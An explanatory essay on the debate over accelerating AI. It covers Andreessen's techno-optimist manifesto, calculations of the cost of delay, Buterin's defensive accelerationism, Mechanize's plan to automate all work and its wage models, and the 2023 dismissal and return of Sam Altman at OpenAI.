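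Compound growth makes this more persuasive than it may sound. An economy growing at 2 percent a year becomes about seven times as large in a century, while one growing at 3 percent becomes about 19 times as large. If safety rules permanently took one percentage point off growth, our great-grandchildren would be much poorer than they would otherwise have been. But a rule that delays one technology by a year has a much smaller effect. If growth then resumes at 3 percent, the economy will stay one year behind, or about 3 percent smaller.

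Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value their technology creates. The manifesto concludes that innovation is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio". Nordhaus's finding is a strong reason to be grateful to inventors, but only when their technology does more good than harm.

Andreessen borrows Land's idea of a "techno-capital machine" and insists that the machine works for humanity. He says its enemies are bad ideas rather than bad people. He claims that technology has suffered six decades of "mass demoralization" under names that include existential risk, trust and safety, tech ethics, risk management and the precautionary principle. Fortune described the essay as a defence of libertarian capitalism and a tirade against collectivism, institutions and risk management.

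The list groups very different things. People who advocate "de-growth" want a smaller economy, while many people who worry about existential risk want enormous growth and fear that a catastrophe would end it. A trust and safety team may spend its time removing fraudsters from a website. Andreessen also lists regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels as enemies, though governments have often used the kind of regulator he distrusts to fight monopolies.

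### Whether delay is a form of murder

The manifesto's most notorious claim is that slowing AI causes deaths and that these deaths are "a form of murder". 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* took this to cover regulation, although some regulations don't slow AI. Murder normally requires an intention to kill, which someone who delays a technology to prevent deaths doesn't have. But Andreessen is right that delay can kill, and the victims are hard to notice because nobody knows which patients an earlier cure would have saved.

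Suppose a year's delay causes 6 million deaths, instead of the million in the earlier example, and extinction would kill 8 billion people. The delay saves more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 6 million divided by 8 billion, or 0.075 percentage points. To favor the delay, someone who thinks the risk is 5 percent would have to believe that a year of safety work could reduce it to below 4.925 percent. Someone who thinks the whole risk is below 0.075 percent should reject the delay, because even eliminating the risk would save fewer than 6 million lives on average.

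The required reduction changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Required fall in extinction risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One year's delay costs 6 million lives | 0.075 |
| It costs 1 million lives | 0.0125 |
| It costs 62 million lives, about as many as now die each year from all causes | 0.78 |
| The delay lasts ten years and costs 6 million lives a year | 0.75 |
| One year costs 6 million lives, but there is only a one-in-ten chance that other countries join in and the delay works | 0.75 if it works |
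| One year costs 6 million lives, and 100 billion future people count a tenth as much as people alive today | 0.033 |
| The same 100 billion people count fully | 0.0056 |

Andreessen's argument also requires that the delay affect the AI that would save lives. He mentions car crashes, pandemics and deaths from friendly fire. A pause in training the most capable general models might postpone some cures, but it needn't stop anyone from improving self-driving cars. A pause could also increase the risk of extinction if it let a less careful developer take the lead, and then the lives lost to the delay would bring no gain in safety.

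The greatest difference comes from how much future people count. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years in settling the universe. He argued that every moment of delay wastes energy that could have supported vast numbers of lives, which on its own seems to support Andreessen. But the universe will remain usable for billions of years, and extinction would lose all of that time. One percent of at least a billion years is at least 10 million years.

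In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom counted only people who are already alive and got a very different answer. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could give them the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. This is about 0.07 percent a year, which would mean a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now is better than never launching it when:

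(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If successful AI gave people 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be about 33 percent.

The formula compares launching now with never launching, but few people who support a delay want it to last forever. Bostrom therefore asks how long to wait if the risk falls over time. Someone with the world's average risk of death has about a 0.78 percent chance of dying in a given year. If launching today carries a 20 percent risk, waiting a year improves that person's chance of surviving the launch only if the risk falls below about 19.4 percent. In Bostrom's fuller model, the best delay is usually no more than a few years unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the danger soon passes, and very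 slow progress does too because waiting achieves little. The best delay is longer if people care somewhat less about the distant future.

Bostrom supports part of Andreessen's case, because he thinks people alive today would have reason to accept a surprisingly high risk. But under many of his assumptions, he recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Such a pause would require someone with the power to make a developer hold back a finished system, and Andreessen's campaign against restraints would prevent anyone from having that power. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

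In a preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom emphasises that he left out other important factors, including the point of view of future people. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says that Bostrom's paper argues for "AI accelerationism", a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

How much risk is acceptable also depends on who is deciding. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. A dying billionaire and a healthy child would choose different dates for deploying AGI, and neither should make that choice for the other.

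### The historical case against precaution

Techno-optimists often cite nuclear power as proof that caution can kill. In the manifesto, Andreessen says that people invented the precautionary principle to stop civilian nuclear power, and calls this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. Historians usually trace the principle to West German policy on air pollution in the early 1970s, so he seems to be wrong about its origin. American utilities also cancelled reactors because construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected, although regulation added to the cost.

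His broader point has better support. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear power stations and burned more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions where prices rose by different amounts. They found that people facing higher prices used less electricity and that more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities with only 28 percent of the population. An existing estimate attributed 1,232 deaths to the evacuation after the accident. Radiation killed very few people, if any, so the caution probably killed more people than the accident did.

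The figure is a statistical estimate that leaves out any accidents the shutdown prevented. It also leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, which would strengthen the case against the shutdown. The comparison with AI is harder to make, because Japanese officials had decades of operating records for reactors, while developers of superintelligence have none, and because the worst reactor accident can't kill everyone. The study is a good argument for counting the harms of caution, but it can't show that they exceed the benefits in the case of AI.

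Drug approval is the other favourite example. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year fell by more than half after the law, and he concluded that patients were worse off. His critics replied that the decline had begun before the law and also occurred in other countries. Congress had acted after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Few Americans were affected because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept asking for better evidence of the drug's safety.

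The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus draws the opposite lesson from drug approval. In May 2023, three weeks before Andreessen's first essay, he told a Senate hearing that AI should go through a safety review like the one for drugs before companies release it widely. Marcus has long doubted that chatbots like today's will lead to superintelligence. He worries more about unreliable systems and misinformation, so Andreessen's argument about living machines doesn't address his concerns. Andreessen could answer that reviewing every AI product would repeat the delays Peltzman described. Reviewing only the most capable models would avoid many of those delays.

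### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied to the manifesto in November 2023 with "My techno-optimism", an essay of about 10,000 words, according to Fortune. He agrees with Andreessen about a great deal, including that technology has made life longer and better and that delaying it usually does more harm than people realise. He also shares the accelerationists' fear of concentrated power. Unchained quotes him complaining of "far too many plans to save the world" that rely on giving a small group extreme and opaque power.

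But Buterin thinks AI is different from earlier inventions, because it could become more intelligent than humans and replace them as the dominant species. He also denies that the pursuit of profit will automatically send technology in a good direction. He thinks people have to choose the direction, and proposes that they speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone more power to attack or dominate others. He calls this d/acc, where the "d" stands for "defensive", but also for "decentralised" or "differential".

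Buterin gives Switzerland as an example of why defence matters. Its mountains made it hard to conquer, which helped a free and decentralised society survive there. He wants technology to give everyone similar protection. Better ventilation, ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air, and early detection of viruses in sewage would make pandemics less dangerous, whether they arose naturally or were started by terrorists or an AI. Software that programmers can mathematically prove correct would be harder to hack. Tools that let people with opposing views agree on corrections to false posts could limit misinformation without a censor.

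Andreessen also wants governments and companies to use AI for defence, so the two men differ mainly over whether the market will produce enough defence. Nordhaus's finding supports Buterin. If inventors keep only 2 percent of the value they create, they will often neglect inventions that are worth a lot to society but earn them little. For example, a shop that installs air filters also protects its customers' families, who don't pay for the filters.

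The essay appealed to people who were tired of choosing sides. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that the essay offered a more nuanced perspective than Andreessen's. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, valued how it combined ideas that people often see as conflicting.

Its main difficulty is that defence and attack often use the same knowledge. A biologist who learns how a virus spreads can design a better vaccine or a worse virus. Someone also has to decide which projects are defensive enough to fund. Buterin prefers to spread that decision among many donors and users. But his list of protective technologies includes blockchains, the basis of his fortune, so his judgement deserves the same scrutiny as Andreessen's.

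Timing is another difficulty, because fitting air filters in millions of buildings could take decades and AI may advance faster than that. In "d/acc: one year later", published in January 2025, Buterin wrote that if superintelligence might arrive within several years, speeding up good technologies would not be enough, and people would also have to slow down dangerous ones. He preferred to begin with legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI that causes harm.

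If that proved too weak, he suggested a worldwide "soft pause" that would cut the available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an authorization every week. The signatures would apply to every chip at once, so nobody could shut down a rival's machines while keeping their own running. In July 2025 he returned to defence in a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills humanity. He argued that *AI 2027* gives the attacker astonishing new technology but assumes that everyone else's protection would hardly improve.

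The soft pause differs greatly from the manifesto and closely resembles the control over computers that Andreessen warned about in June 2023. Buterin's design makes favouritism harder, but the three bodies could still abuse their power by refusing to sign. Chip makers would also have to build the locks years before anyone needed them, so governments would have to decide on the system while people still disagreed about the danger.

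## Mechanize and the plan to automate all work

Andreessen says that AI will not cause mass unemployment, but the founders of Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up, want to make human labour unnecessary. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett launched the company in April 2025 after working at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress and that Besiroglu had co-founded. Their announcement, which Mowshowitz reprints in *You Better Mechanize*, gives their goal as "the full automation of the economy".

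Mechanize sells training material to AI developers. According to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for ‘Automation of All Work’*, Besiroglu described its products as virtual work environments, benchmarks and training data. An environment might be a simulated office computer with a faulty program that an AI agent is told to repair. The agent makes many attempts, an automatic test checks each one, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Developers want such exercises because the internet contains plenty of finished text but few records of somebody doing a job from start to finish.

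The founders measured their market by total wages, which eWeek reports as about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Most of the reaction on social media was hostile, as Dyos (2025) recounts in *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims*. Mowshowitz thinks the founders are wrong to believe that human-level AI is fairly distant and that its problems will be easy to solve, but concedes that anyone who believed this would have good reason to start the company.

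### The argument that the future is fixed

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. Barriers can delay the water, but it still reaches the valley floor.

Mechanize's founders start from the fact that inventions depend on one another. Nobody could build a telescope before someone learned to grind lenses. Once the earlier inventions exist, the founders argue, the next one follows quickly, often in two places at once. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and standing armies, although their societies had developed separately for more than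 10,000 years. The founders infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which people discover rather than choose.

Knowing how to build a technology doesn't force anyone to build it, so the founders also argue that a country that refuses one with quick and overwhelming advantages will fall behind the countries that accept it. They think AI is such a technology because it could raise productivity in almost every activity. They also expect AI to go beyond assisting workers and replace them. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. The founders conclude that people can choose only whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do it. They prefer to hasten it because they expect it to bring medical cures and great wealth.

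Land and Sutton also regard the outcome as inevitable, but the founders of Mechanize give more historical cases that a reader can check.

### Technologies that people delayed or gave up

A list of simultaneous inventions can't show that people build everything they could, because any useful device that every society passed over would be missing from it.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, whose company Workshop Labs builds AI meant to help individuals stay in work, gives an example of a neglected invention. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but had no carts, although the Maya built paved roads, including one more than sixty miles long. Some historians blame the lack of suitable animals, but Drago points out that people could have pushed wheelbarrows. Mechanize's founders could answer that carts did eventually reach Mexico, with the Spanish. That would fit their theory,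 but the delay lasted for centuries and mattered to the people who had to carry loads in the meantime.

The founders acknowledge that human cloning looks like a genuine counterexample. They answer that cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a meaningful advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation. This answer is reasonable, and it makes cloning a poor guide to AI, which could give an advantage within months.

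Mechanize's founders have a similar answer about nuclear power. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while neighbouring France still gets most of its electricity from them, which shows that rich countries can make opposite choices. But a country without reactors can burn coal or gas instead. The founders say the real test is a technology with no substitute, and their example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them.

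The example of nuclear weapons supports their case less than they suggest. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it today, although others, such as Japan and Germany, have the industry to build it. South Africa made six bombs and then dismantled them. Treaties, inspections and allies' promises of protection have persuaded most governments to do without a weapon that nothing else can replace. But they didn't stop the first few countries from building it. An agreement on AI might likewise limit how many countries build the most dangerous systems but come too late to restrain those in the lead.

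The history of biological weapons offers evidence for both sides. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and most countries later joined a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union joined but then secretly ran an enormous programme, the kind of cheating Verdon expects under any pause in AI. Yet the United States gave up its weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union and does not seem to have suffered for it. It still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, though, and a country that gave up advanced AI might have no equivalent protection.

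These cases narrow the founders' thesis to the claim that nobody can forgo a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago objects that this is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that an abandoned technology never offered a decisive advantage. The founders could answer him by stating in advance how large and how quick the advantage must be, but they don't. Still, they are probably right that AI would give its users a bigger advantage than cloning would.

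They also admit that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and many safety bodies want no more than that. Delay may not need a treaty, since towns could slow AI by refusing to host data centres. Data centres became a core issue for many voters in the November 2026 elections, according to the L.A. Times article *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink*.

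People can also influence the order in which technologies arrive. Drago's example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with coal. He wants investors and engineers to do the same for AI that assists workers. He and the founders of Mechanize are both recruiting for the futures they describe, so neither is a disinterested forecaster. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes a broader objection in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*. He grants that humanity is not a very coordinated agent now, but thinks it is becoming more of one, and that a civilisation able to act on its intentions could choose its path.

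Drago also argues that people who truly believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to work for it. This is unfair to the founders, who say the timing is still undecided. A doctor can hasten a recovery that would have happened anyway. But if only the timing is undecided, their case for the company depends on whether automating work sooner is better, and that depends on what full automation would do to people who live on their wages.

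### Opposite forecasts, same policy

Andreessen attributes fears about job losses to the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does leaves less for people. In 1900 about 40 percent of American workers were on farms, and today fewer than 2 percent are. Machines took over most of the farm work, food became cheaper, and people spent the savings on other things, which created jobs elsewhere. According to NAB Amplify's summary of his June 2023 essay, Andreessen expects AI to raise productivity and create jobs in the same way. Two years later he called the idea that AI will "destroy all the jobs" an economic fallacy (Fortune, 2025).

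David George, a general partner at his firm, continued the argument in May 2026, calling the "AI job apocalypse" a "complete fantasy" (Fortune, 2026). Ben Horowitz, the firm's other founder, has pointed out that AI has been improving since at least 2012 without destroying jobs as predicted. That is weak evidence about the future, because the systems of 2012 could label photographs but couldn't do an accountant's work.

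Barnett had already answered the lump-of-labour argument. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), he agrees that people could always find something to do. But he thinks it is misleading to reassure workers with the principle of comparative advantage, as commentators often do. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because an hour of her legal work is worth more than an hour of typing. Both benefit, but the principle doesn't determine what the secretary earns. If a machine can do an hour of his typing for a cent, he can keep the job only by accepting about a cent an hour, which is too little to live on without another income.

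Barnett's own argument rests on diminishing returns. Each extra worker adds less to output if other things that production needs, such as factories and land, don't grow as fast. He uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour and K is capital, such as factories and roads. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is a × Y / L. An AI that can do any job counts as an additional worker. Take a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, and add eleven AI workers for every human, each as productive as a person:

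| What else grows | Output, compared with before | Human wage, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.4 times | 0.37 times |
| Capital and technology, enough to raise output tenfold | 10 times | 0.83 times |
| Capital, by as much as labour | 12 times | Unchanged |

In every row, labour as a whole still receives 60 percent of output. But only one worker in twelve is now human, so humans receive 5 percent and the AIs' owners receive the other 55. Wages rise if technology improves fast enough, and Barnett thinks this could continue for many years, but he doubts it can last forever. Even 1 percent annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which he considers physically impossible. Land and energy would then become the limits, and an AI might need less of both than a person.

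In January 2025 Barnett estimated a roughly one-in-three chance that wages would fall below what a human needs to survive within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. He then helped found Mechanize to bring about full automation. Few other advocates of faster AI openly accept this much disruption.

Andreessen opposes slowing AI because he expects workers to keep good jobs, while the founders of Mechanize oppose it because they expect people to prosper without jobs. If Mechanize achieves its main aim, Andreessen's reassurance to workers will prove false. A government that believes Andreessen's forecast would need to help people move to new jobs, while one that believes Barnett's would need to give them an income without a job.

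### What payroll records show

So far, the effects of AI on employment are much smaller than Barnett forecasts. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined records from ADP, which runs the payrolls of many American companies. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared young workers in the most and least exposed ones. They also compared workers within the same company, so that a firm shrinking for other reasons would not distort the result.

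The first version, from August 2025, found that since late 2022 employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. Because this figure is relative, employment in the most exposed occupations may have fallen by less, or not at all. For example, if a firm's least exposed young workforce grew from 100 to 110, a 13 percent gap would leave a most exposed group that also started at 100 at about 96. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs, and the decline was concentrated where people use AI to replace work rather than assist with it. In an August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", the three economists put employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs 19 percent below that of their peers.

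The gap may have other causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a tax change made it more expensive to employ software engineers. Comparing workers within the same firm removes much of the effect of these factors, and the 2025 result held when the economists excluded technology companies. But a firm short of money may stop hiring junior programmers before junior cleaners, regardless of what AI can do. Unemployment among recent graduates had also risen above the national rate before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so AI can't have started their difficulties.

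In a 2025 paper, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven AI-exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They found almost no effect from AI, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1 percent. Their data ended in 2024, before AI agents could do much work alone, and an average across all ages could hide losses among young workers.

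The American figures are a reason to worry about entry-level jobs, and they make it harder to dismiss all fear of job losses as a fallacy, but they don't show that human labour is becoming worthless. Neither camp's long-term forecast has been properly tested yet, because AI still can't do every job.

### Who would receive the gains

In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil expect wages to collapse while most people become much richer. They point out that people can also live on investments, rent and government payments. Children once had to work on farms, but as machines made families richer, parents sent them to school instead. The founders think adults could be freed from work in the same way. The comparison leaves out that those children had parents who earned a living and could vote.

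In the middle row of the table, output before automation is 1 and wages are 60 percent of it, or 0.6. After automation, output is 10 and wages are 5 percent of it, or 0.5. Workers as a group earn a sixth less, while all other income rises from 0.4 to 9.5, nearly 24 times as much. Someone with no property and no government payments would be poorer, so automation wouldn't automatically benefit everyone.

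Making up the loss would take a transfer of 0.1, only about 1 percent of the 9.5 in non-wage income. Giving workers the same tenfold gain as the economy would take 5.5, or 58 percent of that income. Voters could choose any amount between these, and the founders are right that even a modest share would make people far richer than they are now.

Ownership would help too. The poorer half of American households hold roughly 2.5 percent of household wealth. If that wealth earned the same return as everyone else's, it would bring them about 0.24, probably more than their income before taxes and benefits today. But much of it is in houses and cars, and many families have no wealth left after subtracting their debts.

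The founders therefore rely on the state to support people without property. They calculate that if tax revenue rose tenfold, the United States could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. Revenue wouldn't rise tenfold under present laws, though, because about a third of federal revenue comes from payroll taxes, which would shrink along with wages. Congress would have to tax the owners of AI much more heavily.

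They expect democracies to do this, because public social spending has grown from under 10 percent of national income a century ago to between 15 and 35 percent today, despite the wishes of the rich. Drago doubts that this growth would continue under full automation. Governments have had a reason to educate workers and keep them healthy, because workers produced the wealth and could withhold their labour. The founders cite Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens enjoy generous pensions. Drago replies that in most states that depend on oil, the rulers profit while the people suffer. Where ordinary citizens do better, it is usually because they can threaten the rulers' power, and he fears that automated policing would remove that threat.

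The problem is worse across borders. By Mechanize's figures, about 70 percent of the world's wages are earned outside the United States. A country whose call centres closed could not tax a data centre in Texas to support their former workers. The founders themselves express confidence only about poor people who are citizens of rich democracies.

These sums all assume that output would rise tenfold, which the founders call a very conservative estimate. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama is sceptical of the faith in intelligence behind such forecasts. In his Persuasion column *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (2025), he describes Silicon Valley as a cathedral for the worship of geniuses and argues that AI has many answers but can't build a new society by itself. A railway project shows why this matters for growth. If half the time needed to build the railway goes on design and half on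 permits, land purchases and construction, an AI that designs it instantly only halves the total time. Robots might speed up the construction, but they wouldn't settle disputes over whose land the track should cross.

Barnett similarly says that railway permits are slow when he explains why AI workers could multiply faster than the equipment they need. In his model, the resulting shortage of equipment lowers wages. If output only doubled while labour's share still fell to 5 percent, total wages would drop from 60 percent to 10 percent of the original output, and just restoring workers' old income would take about 26 percent of all other income instead of 1 percent.

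## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman at OpenAI

In his October 2023 manifesto, Andreessen counted risk management among the enemies of progress. A month later, four OpenAI directors dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, using the strongest power any safety body then had over an AI developer. He returned within five days. Most of what the participants have said since, some of it under oath in 2026, does not fit well with the common view that this was a contest which accelerationists won and effective altruists lost.

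### A board with a duty to humanity

OpenAI's founders considered a government project and an ordinary start-up before they chose a nonprofit in 2015. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, they saw no feasible way to get the government to do the work and didn't want a single for-profit company to control superintelligence. By 2019 they needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, so the nonprofit created a company that could take investors' money.

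OpenAI (2019) called this company "capped-profit". Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of its mission, ahead of their own financial stakes. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in it, and those who did couldn't vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) explain the structure as a way of keeping the nonprofit's charitable purposes first.

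The directors formally answered to humanity and could overrule everyone who stood to make money, but they relied on Altman and his managers to tell them what the company was doing.

Three directors left OpenAI's board during 2023, and nobody replaced them. The remaining six were Altman; Greg Brockman, later a large political donor; Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre. Under the bylaws, any four of them could remove the other two without warning.

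### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner dismissed Altman on a video call. The board's announcement (OpenAI, 2023) gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and no examples. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people left that day, including the director of research.

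Investors spent Saturday pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday he went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, but the talks failed and the board hired Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. Around midnight, Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, announced that Altman and Brockman would join the company to lead a new research team.

On Monday the staff published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman unless the board resigned. In the end 745 of about 770 employees (97 percent) signed it, including Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

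Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, although he had voted for the dismissal. Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Microsoft received a non-voting seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

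### The case against effective altruists on boards

Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, made the accelerationist argument most directly. He was not a spokesman for e/acc, but his conclusion was what one would expect from Verdon and Andreessen. In The Information's *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, he blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and said its misapplication could have delayed free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He mocked Toner's job title as the kind that gives people a false sense that they understand how entrepreneurs innovate. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* (2023) likewise blamed fear of AI.

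Khosla was impatient with OpenAI's structure even before the crisis. Semafor's *How effective altruism led to a crisis at OpenAI* reports that at a conference the week before, he asked who "freaking cares" about structure if you're talking about changing the world. The structure had some bearing on his firm's investment, which was made on terms that put the Charter first.

Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, but Sutskever and D'Angelo were not known as effective altruists, and two votes out of six were not enough to remove anyone. Shear's appointment seemed to support Khosla more strongly, since Shear had said a few months earlier that he wanted AI development to go much more slowly. But on taking the job, Shear denied that the board had removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety, and said he wouldn't have accepted without the board's support for selling OpenAI's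 models.

Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* compares Altman's dismissal with an attempt in 2018 to force Sam Bankman-Fried out of Alameda Research, the trading firm he founded. Effective altruists at the firm thought he was dishonest and reckless, but they lacked the power to remove him and resigned. He went on to commit one of the largest frauds in American history. The episode shows that people in this movement had previously tried to remove a chief executive for reasons unrelated to slowing a technology, though it proves nothing about Altman.

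A sounder criticism of the directors, whatever their philosophy, is that they dismissed the head of a company worth tens of billions of dollars without telling the staff why, and could not explain the decision when the staff asked. Even Platformer, which defends the idea of a nonprofit board, says this one badly botched its role.

### What the directors and managers said later

The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and reported in March 2024. It interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI then gave Altman his board seat back. The company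 published only the summary, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the evidence.

Toner said in a podcast interview two months later that Altman had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT, had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

Sworn testimony came in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit reached trial. According to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026), Toner again described "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause. The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. She said Sutskever's approach to her had been a starting point. *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026)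 reports that Sutskever testified he had spent months gathering evidence. Altman told the court he was honest and trustworthy.

Murati's testimony is the most useful because it helped and hurt both sides. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports her saying that Altman told different people opposite things and sometimes deceived her. Yet she had wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared the company was about to fall apart. She now runs a rival AI company, so she has a motive to criticise Altman but none to say he should have kept his job.

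*Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati also testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she said no.

This makes WilmerHale's finding easier to interpret. The directors apparently weren't trying to stop a particular model or slow the company down, so Khosla's account of their motives is probably wrong. But a board that relies on the chief executive for information about safety can't oversee it unless he is candid. In that sense the dispute concerned safety, whether or not anyone involved feared superintelligence.

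Some of the testimony calls for more caution. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had expressed extreme concern about not being informed of ChatGPT's release, but she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. The jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, so it never had to decide whether the directors had good reason to dismiss Altman. Headlines such as *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) are accurate but don't show whether the dismissal was justified.

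### Who brought Altman back

Some critics of accelerationism agreed with its supporters that the accelerationists had won. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* called the outcome "a resounding victory for 'effective accelerationists'", but also attributed it to very rich people who disliked a nonprofit's personnel decision. These explanations are different, because an investor who wants to protect his money has reason to bring back a successful chief executive whatever he thinks of accelerationism.

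The employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares at an $86 billion valuation, and the crisis endangered the sale. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* argues that the staff letter would have meant more if the signatories had not stood to gain from that valuation.

Employees' loyalty to Altman is harder to measure. Carter (2023), in *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk*, reports that some signatories could lose their visas if they left, and takes this as a sign of how much loyalty Altman inspired. People who accept a personal risk usually mean what they sign. However, Microsoft's offer of jobs reduced the risk, and it fell further as more colleagues signed. Toner later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. Others, like Murati, may have mainly wanted to keep the company alive.

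The employees' letter shows that the staff wanted the board gone, but almost nothing about why. Comparing the shareholdings of those who signed and those who didn't would reveal little, because only about 25 people didn't sign. Investors' motives are clearer, since they openly lobbied for Altman and had obvious financial reasons to. The evidence for an ideological motive is the weakest. No one has shown that many employees were accelerationists, and Altman himself had asked the Senate six months earlier to license the most powerful AI models.

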